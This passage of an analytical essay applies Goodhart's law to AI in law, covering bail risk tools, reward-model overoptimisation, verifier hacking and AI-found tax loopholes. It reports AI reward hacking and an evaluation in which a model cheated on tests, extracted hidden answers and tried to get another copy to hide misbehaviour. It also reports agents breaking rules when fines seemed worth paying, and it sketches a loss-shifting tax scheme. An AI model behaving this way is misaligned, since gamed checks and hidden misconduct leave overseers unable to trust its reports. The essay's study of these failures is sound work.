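| Rule | m | e | Judge sets bail above | Reoffenders among those released |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No recommendation | 5 | 0 | 20% risk | 8 of 80 |
| Release recommended, easy to override | 4 | 0 | 25% risk | 8 of 80 |
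| Release recommended, written reasons required | 4 | 0.6 | 40% risk | 14 of 100 |
| Release binding | 4 | Override forbidden | Never | 14 of 100 |

If the judge can easily override the tool, the result doesn't change, because the judge still acts on the 30 per cent risk of the people who made threats. A duty to write reasons for an override could have the same effect as a binding rule if it is burdensome enough, because the judge would know about the threats but no longer find it worthwhile to act on them. A legislature might accept six more offences in return for 20 fewer detentions, but it could not make that choice knowingly if it believed the forecast of 10 per cent.

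The Kentucky study shows that judges were not responding only to new information about risk. It doesn't prove that they were worried about blame, since some may have followed the recommendation out of respect for the legislature. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2024) gives the blame explanation some further support. In that study, judges seeking re-election were much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants just before the vote, and their decisions returned to normal soon afterwards. Following the score more closely increased detention but barely changed rates of pretrial misconduct.

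Requiring judges to give reasons could still be worthwhile if the requirement is light. The few words Kentucky judges gave by phone probably taught the tool's developers very little, but a full written justification might discourage judges from using what they know. Judges could instead indicate on a short form whether they had found an error in the record, had learned something the tool did not consider, or disagreed with the policy behind the recommendation. The county could then correct the data in the first case and look for a missing risk factor in the second. Disagreements about policy should go to whoever wrote the recommendation, because retraining the tool wouldn't resolve them.

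A binding rule would make judges more consistent, which matters in a place like Harris County. It would also take the tool beyond the conditions researchers have tested, because nearly all the evidence comes from courts where judges could easily overrule it. A county that wants more consistency could begin with release recommendations based on forecasts it has checked locally, and still let judges depart from them for a specific threat or an error in the record.

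### Which failures need a judge's reliance?

A bail forecast can fulfill itself only if a judge acts on the score. The failure involving the 20 people who made threats likewise occurs only if a judge releases them because of the tool. Regressional error can arise without a judge, but it harms more defendants as judges base more decisions on the ranking. Evidence that the tools change judges' decisions only modestly is therefore reassuring about all three failures, at least on average and under present rules.

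Judges' limited reliance on scores is much less reassuring about errors in the data. Uneven arrest rates distort a score whether or not judges use it, and so does moving the tool to a county with less violence. Detention can also lead to a guilty plea that raises a person's next score, even if the judge never looked at the current one. The higher score then does harm only if a later judge relies on it.

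Gaming depends on how people believe the judge will use the score. A defence lawyer usually can't tell how much weight a judge will give a questionnaire score, so it makes sense to prepare the client for the questions. The answers may therefore become less reliable even if the judge ignores the score.

Sceptical judges offer little protection against failures that begin outside the courtroom. A police force can create a feedback loop by following its own crime maps, and the resulting arrests may take years to reach a judge as part of a criminal record. A judge who checks every citation can keep an invented case out of a ruling, but the failure began earlier, when the developer trained the model that invented it.

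## What does each variant predict about stronger AI systems in law?

A stronger AI system can search more widely for whatever scores highly, whether the score comes from a reward model, a citation checker or the wording of a tax code. How this affects the real goal depends on the errors in the score. Researchers have measured this in language models and derived parts of it mathematically, but nobody appears to have tested the resulting predictions in a court, so applying them to law is inference.

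### How true quality rises and then falls

In the best-known measurements, from 2022, Gao and colleagues studied what happens to real quality as developers optimise a language model harder for an imperfect score. Because human ratings are expensive, they used a scoring model with six billion parameters in place of human judges and treated its scores as the truth. They then trained smaller scoring models to imitate it and optimised against those. As optimisation increased, the larger model's score rose, peaked and then fell.

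In the simplest version, software writes n responses and keeps the one that the imitation scores highest. The gain in the true score is then approximately

d(α − βd), where d = √(log n − (n − 1)/n).

Here d measures how far the selection has moved from the model's ordinary output, α is the initial rate of improvement, and β determines how quickly errors offset that improvement. True quality peaks at d = α/(2β). If α were 1 and β were 0.25, choosing the best of three drafts would improve true quality by 0.55, and choosing the best of 148 would give the largest possible gain, 1.00. The best of 1,000 would give 0.95, but the best of 60,000, the widest search in the experiment, would give only 0.66. Reinforcement learning, which changes the model itself, produced a curve of the form d(α − β log d).

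A larger scoring model, or one trained on more comparisons, generally led to higher true scores. The size of the model that wrote the responses mattered less. The larger of two writers started out better and gained less from optimisation, but its true score peaked at almost the same value of d. This counts against the idea that a more capable model necessarily exploits its scorer more. But Gao and colleagues compared only two sizes of writer, and they considered their models too weak to manipulate the scorer deliberately. They warn that the curves may not hold for models that can.

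### Why rare errors matter most

*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, by El-Mahdi El-Mhamdi and Lê-Nguyên Hoang, gives a mathematical account of when stronger selection becomes harmful. They start from the familiar model in which the score equals the goal plus an independent error, and ask whether higher scores still go with better results among the top scorers. If the goal and the error are both normally distributed, the correlation in that group shrinks towards zero extremely slowly. If the error follows a power law with a thicker tail than the goal's, so that huge errors are rare but still occur, the correlation can turn negative.

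Suppose a score has an overall correlation of 0.99 with the goal. By El-Mhamdi and Hoang's rough rules, if the score's error is normally distributed, a selector could pick the top one in 50 billion before the score stopped being informative. If the error follows a power law, picking fewer than the top 14 per cent might already do harm.

In an invented example of how this could happen with legal drafts, an automated grader measures a brief's quality perfectly, except that one draft in 10,000 contains a phrase that triggers a huge, erratic bonus. Those drafts are of average quality. Quality follows a normal curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.

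| Drafts searched | Chance that a flawed draft wins | Average true quality of the winner |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1% | 1.5 |
| 100 | 1% | 2.5 |
| 1,000 | 10% | 2.9 |
| 10,000 | 63% | 1.4 |
| 100,000 | Over 99.9% | 0.0 |

A developer who tested the grader on 1,000 random drafts would probably never see the phrase. Bail scores are less exposed to this kind of failure because the error in a probability can't exceed 100 percentage points and a court chooses among a limited number of defendants. A program that searches millions of possible texts or transactions has neither limit.

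Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, drop the assumption that the error is unrelated to the goal. When both are normal and the goal varies more than the error, harder selection still improves the goal, even though the correlation fades. They call this the benign case. In their harmful case, the largest errors belong to the worst outcomes, and the average value of the goal among cases scoring above m falls roughly in proportion to

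1/m^(b − 1),

where b describes the tail of the error. Doubling the threshold cuts the average to a quarter if b is 3 and to an eighth if b is 4. A higher b means a thinner tail, so here the thinner tail does more damage, which is the reverse of what one might expect. A grader of briefs could have this kind of error if lawyers with the weakest cases put the most effort into impressive padding. But Majka and El-Mhamdi constructed their example to make a mathematical point, and they call for studies of how common heavy-tailed errors are in practice.

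### Checkers that accept wrong answers

Developers now train many models against verifiers, which are automatic checks of whether an answer is right. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues, 2026) studied imperfect verifiers in a setting that resembles legal reasoning. A small language model had to explain why a set of access rules allowed or blocked a request. The rules were computer code and covered only 124,416 possible situations, so the researchers could calculate exactly which facts had decided each case.

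Training against an exact check raised the accuracy of the model's reasons from 0.731 to an average of 0.871. When the check tested only whether the cited facts were sufficient to justify the decision, the reported score reached 0.940 while the true score fell to 0.667. The model had learned to add unnecessary facts, in one case citing eight when only three mattered, because the check did not penalize them.

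Some imperfect verifiers did no harm, because they still ranked better explanations above worse ones. The researchers could predict much of this before training by measuring how often a verifier ranked the worse of two explanations higher. The sufficiency check did so 21 per cent of the time. But the size of the damage varied between repeated experiments, so the figures don't apply to a legal product.

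Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, explain why a developer may not notice a verifier's errors. Suppose training raises the share of responses that the verifier accepts from 60 to 80 per cent, but the share of accepted responses that are wrong also rises, from 10 to 40 per cent. The share of all responses that are both accepted and correct then falls from 54 to 48 per cent, but the developer sees only the rise in acceptance. Moya and colleagues prove that the training record would look the same if every accepted response were right, so no analysis of that record alone can reveal the errors.

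The proof assumes that the developer knows nothing else about which answers are correct. A developer can learn more by paying lawyers to read some of the accepted answers, and Moya and colleagues show how to use such audits to reduce wrong answers while increasing right ones.

### Better predictions of arrest

For risk tools, regressional Goodhart suggests that stronger models will converge on the best possible forecast of rearrest and then stop getting better at predicting crime. Suppose a person's risk of arrest is the sum of two independent parts, one from offending and one from how heavily police patrol the area. If policing accounts for a third of the variance, a perfect forecast of arrest risk has a correlation with offending of √(2/3), or 0.82. If policing accounts for half, the correlation is 0.71. A more powerful model can approach this limit but not raise it. It may also pick up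 more of the policing part, as the complex tool did in the neighbourhood model.

Language models have a similar limit. Under the formula Gao and colleagues derived, collecting fresh ratings during training raises the final true score but has no effect on the regressional part of the loss. Their experiment also left out any gap between the ratings and what people really want, which is the closest equivalent to the gap between arrests and crimes.

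Researchers could test the forecast by tracking a sample of released defendants through both arrest records and a confidential survey of offending. The forecast would be wrong if each new generation of models improved by similar amounts at predicting arrests and self-reported offending, in both heavily and lightly policed areas.

### Validation when courts follow the score

Judges still overrule risk scores and release some high-scoring defendants, so researchers can see what those defendants do. The causal variant predicts that this evidence will shrink if judges come to trust stronger systems more. Suppose a tool recommends detention for 1,000 people a year, 30 per cent of whom would be rearrested if released. If judges detain half of them, the county can estimate the rearrest rate to within about four percentage points. If judges detain 99 per cent, only ten people are released and the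 margin grows to about 28 points. Those ten are also unusual, because a judge had some special reason to release them.

Drafting tools have a similar problem. A developer might measure a model by how often judges reach the result it proposed. Suppose a judge working alone would reach the model's proposed result 80 per cent of the time. If the judge adopts half of its drafts without much thought, measured agreement rises to 90 per cent, although the model is no better. Training the next model on those rulings would train it to match its predecessor's results.

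Judges may not come to rely on the tools more, and if they don't, the problem may never become serious. The claim about evidence can be tested separately if several courts release a small random group of the defendants whom a judge considers safe enough, whatever their scores. Tools retrained on ordinary court records would then predict how this group behaves. If the predictions were as accurate in courts that nearly always follow the score as in courts that often don't, the causal forecast would fail.

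### Unfamiliar arguments and tax plans

The extremal variant predicts that when a program compares thousands of briefs or contract clauses, the one that scores highest is more likely to be of a kind the evaluator's tests never covered. Suppose a company uses software to check contracts for unfair penalties, and tests it on 5,000 contracts written by people. A supplier's program then drafts a million versions of a penalty clause and keeps the one the checker rates best. That version might spread the penalty across three definitions that each look harmless.

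The best available test of such a search comes from tax law. In *Can LLMs Identify Tax Abuse?* (2025), Blair-Stanek, Holzenberger and Van Durme assembled 36 known American schemes for reducing tax, each of which took an expert at least nine hours to reconstruct and verify. They gave two language models the relevant legal texts, a taxpayer's circumstances and a goal, but none of the steps. An expert judged that 11 of the 36 plans from OpenAI's o1-preview worked, and seven of the 36 from Claude 3.5. Both models date from 2024, so the results probably understate what current systems can do.

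One of the working plans appears to be new. It uses an investment fund that the taxpayer shares with other people, and two bets, one of which loses exactly what the other wins. In an example with invented numbers, the taxpayer owns 90 per cent of the fund when the fund sells the losing bet for a $100 loss, and can claim $90 of that loss. The others then put in enough money to reduce the taxpayer's share to 10 per cent. When the fund sells the winning bet for a $100 gain, the taxpayer reports only $10 of it. The taxpayer has a net loss of $80 for tax purposes, although the two bets cancel out.

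The same study suggests that models were less reliable at checking plans than an evaluator should be. The researchers changed a step in each of the 36 schemes so that the scheme would fail, then asked newer models whether the altered version was at least legally arguable. OpenAI's o3 accepted 12, Gemini 2.5 accepted 14 and Claude 4 accepted 20, while an expert would have accepted none. The models' grades for plans written by other models also agreed poorly with the expert's. An authority that relied on such a checker would be vulnerable to plans it had not seen before.

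Thirty-six schemes are too few to show how the checker's reliability changes with the number of candidates searched. Tax lawyers could test this by grading the top-scoring plans from searches of ten, 1,000 and 100,000 candidates without seeing the checker's scores. If the checker agreed with the lawyers equally well at every search size, that would count against the forecast.

### Legal rules as imperfect specifications

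A statute can fail much as a training reward can. *The Governance Misspecification Problem* compares a law's purpose to the ideal specification of an AI system, and the law's wording to the imperfect specification that engineers use. A speed limit of 55 miles an hour is easier to enforce than a duty to drive safely, but it allows some dangerous driving and prohibits some safe driving.

In a 1967 treaty, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed not to place nuclear weapons "in orbit" around the Earth. The Soviet Union then developed missiles that entered an orbital path but came down before completing a full circle, so they were never technically in orbit. This fits adversarial Goodhart, because a party with different aims exploited the gap between the treaty's wording and its purpose. The Soviets did not agree to a ban that covered such missiles until 1979.

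Other gaps appear without anyone looking for them. The US Audio Home Recording Act of 1992 required makers of digital recording equipment to pay royalties, but its definition of a recording excluded music stored on computer hard drives. MP3 players later fell outside the law because they copied music from computers, and the law was obsolete within six years. The cause was a change in conditions, as it is when a risk tool is used in an unfamiliar county.

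Automated search could make deliberate exploitation much easier. In *Can AI expose tax loopholes?*, Fratrič, Holzenberger and Restrepo Amariles (2025) translated selected tax and company laws into code and had a program explore ways for a multinational company to organise its subsidiaries. They compared economically equivalent plans, so after-tax profits should have been nearly the same. Instead, profits varied in sharp steps, and the most profitable plans relied heavily on two provisions of Dutch law. These pointed to the "Dutch sandwich", part of a scheme that companies had used to avoid billions of dollars in tax. They built their model around this known scheme, so the program rediscovered a loophole rather than finding a new one. But a tax authority using their method wouldn't need to guess the loophole in advance, because it could investigate any large unexplained step in profits.

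*Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society* (2026) describes a way to test the search for loopholes on past amendments. A language model receives a regulation as it stood before an amendment closed a loophole, and looks for ways to exploit the regulation. A second model judges whether each strategy uses that loophole, and human reviewers check its judgments. The design is sensible, but a model's training data may describe the amendment. Using only amendments made after the training cutoff would avoid this problem.

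### AI on both sides of a case

Adversarial Goodhart predicts that if both parties to a case have strong AI systems, errors in a legal score or fixed rule will concentrate in whatever the parties can change, such as interview answers or the facts a lawyer concedes. *LegalSim* (2025), a simulation of litigation between AI agents, reports that agents trained to win can find procedural strategies that are legal but harmful. Such a strategy could be a long sequence of filings that costs one side little and the other a great deal.

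The two sides seem likely to expose each other's invented cases and false claims, because each has a reason to do so. They are much less likely to expose a trick that benefits them both, as when a prosecutor and a defence lawyer agree to understate the weight of a drug. Two AI systems could check every combination of charges and agreed facts for a deal that suits both lawyers, and nobody in the negotiation would have a reason to object.

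A court could test the forecast by giving a random half of defence lawyers access to a strong model. If those lawyers used it to prepare clients for a risk questionnaire, but the clients' answers did not change and the score predicted their behaviour as well as everyone else's, the forecast would be wrong, at least for that score.

### When does the AI become the adversary?

In all these examples, the adversary is a tax adviser or lawyer who uses AI to get round a rule. The model in Sahoo and Shenk's experiment, which learned to write long legal-sounding text, wasn't clearly an adversary either, because training could have produced this habit without the model detecting how its answers were scored. The harder case is a model that looks for ways round a check while it is working, against the wishes of the people who assigned the task.

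There is now evidence of this outside law. In June, METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks. It tried to estimate the model's "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. The model often cheated by exploiting bugs in the test environment or using methods the task did not allow. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer.

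| How METR counts cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | Over 270 hours | – |

The estimates differ by a factor of more than 20, although every row describes the same model on the same tasks. METR does not consider any of them a robust measure of the model's abilities. A court that tested a legal model by counting passed checks could face the same uncertainty, and might not notice unless someone looked for cheating.

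It is debatable whether this makes GPT-5.6 Sol an adversary in Manheim and Garrabrant's sense. The model acted on the test itself, and the incidents OpenAI reported to METR included attempts to instruct another copy of the model to conceal evidence of misbehaviour, which looks like adversarial Goodhart. But METR believes that the wording of prompts and instructions can affect how often a model cheats, so some of the cheating may reflect unclear rules or habits from training.

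One way to distinguish the variants is to test whether the model's behaviour depends on what it can learn about the check. A court could give a model the same research tasks under two sets of instructions. One set would state that a lawyer will read every cited case, and the other that software will confirm only that the cases exist. If the model misrepresented more cases under the second set, it would be responding to the check as well as the legal question. This test doesn't require a view on whether the model has wishes or feelings.

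A model can also defeat a law's purpose while doing exactly what its user wants. *Superintelligence and Law* (2026) quotes a prediction that an AI system given the world's financial data and laws, and told to seek "maximum profit legally", would find loopholes that humans could not understand and so would never notice. The claim that humans would never notice goes too far, because officials who did not understand a tax scheme could still see that a company's tax payments had fallen while its profits had not.

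Threatening an AI system with fines may not be enough to stop it from breaking rules. *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?* (Okamoto, Erol and Erol, 2026) tested 12 language models as purchasing assistants for companies and found that stating the penalty for a violation could make the penalty seem worth paying. If breaking a rule saves $5,000 and carries a one in ten chance of a $10,000 fine, a system that only compares expected costs will break it. Pressure from managers and financial incentives also led to many violations, and including the rule in the model's instructions did not reliably prevent them.

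### Can legal institutions keep pace?

Harder optimisation doesn't always make things worse. In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023) trained agents on imperfect rewards in many kinds of small simulated worlds. The true reward eventually fell in 19.3 per cent of the experiments. They also derived a rule for stopping early that provably avoids the fall. The simulated worlds were far simpler than a court, so we can't use the percentage to estimate how often legal systems will fail, but it is evidence against treating collapse as the normal result.

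Courts also rarely depend on a single evaluator. If a flawed argument has a 20 per cent chance of getting past each of three reviewers, and their mistakes are independent, it has only a 0.8 per cent chance of getting past all three. Majka and El-Mhamdi similarly suggest combining several measures of the same goal, though they leave the best way of doing so for future work. The protection is weaker if the reviewers are three programs built on the same language model, because they may share a blind spot. It is also weaker if a party can test arguments on the reviewers privately, since someone who tries 1,000 flawed arguments will find about eight that get past all three.

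Appeals help with this second problem, because a party can't try out 1,000 arguments on an appeal court before filing one. A party could train a model on published opinions to imitate the judges, but the model would make its own errors, and an argument that exploits them may not work on the real judges. However, an appeal court reviews only the cases that somebody brings to it, so it will seldom see a plea bargain that both sides wanted.

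Judges can also refuse to apply a rule literally when doing so would defeat its purpose. The US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, read literally, made it a crime to break a website's terms of service or use an office computer for personal business. Courts adopted narrower readings only after prosecutors had brought several cases. In the dispute over MP3 players, the judges recognised that their reading would "effectively eviscerate the Act" but adopted it anyway because they thought the wording was clear. This discretion is therefore an inconsistent safeguard, and judges who care most about predictable rules may be the least willing to use it.

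AI systems might eventually interpret rules in this way themselves. In *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI*, Kolt, Caputo and colleagues (2026) propose guiding models in situations that their instructions don't cover by adapting methods of legal interpretation, such as reading a rule in light of its purpose. They acknowledge that current systems cannot yet make the moral judgements that some of these methods require. A model that could make those judgements would be less likely to use a loophole, if its developer had also trained it to put the law's purpose above the user's profit.

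Legislatures and courts can write rules that are harder to exploit. *LegalSim* proposes adding a little randomness to court scheduling and making parties pay more when they impose disproportionate costs on the other side. In *When Firms Learn to Game the Rules* (2026), a simulation of companies that learn where legal limits lie, rules designed to resist gaming reduced harm, but companies still operated at the edge of what was allowed. The simulation left out courts, procedural review and lobbying, any of which could slow or redirect the process, so it can't show whether real institutions would adapt quickly enough.

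The outcome may depend on how quickly loopholes are found and closed. A drafter who uses AI to find a loophole before a bill passes can change a sentence, while closing it afterwards may require a new law. Blair-Stanek and colleagues have tried to give the authorities a head start by sharing all 36 of their tax schemes with researchers at the US tax agency and publishing only five. Governments could track progress by recording how long each loophole stays open after someone first uses it. If that time falls as AI search spreads, and losses per loophole don't rise, the more pessimistic forecasts about tax law will look wrong.
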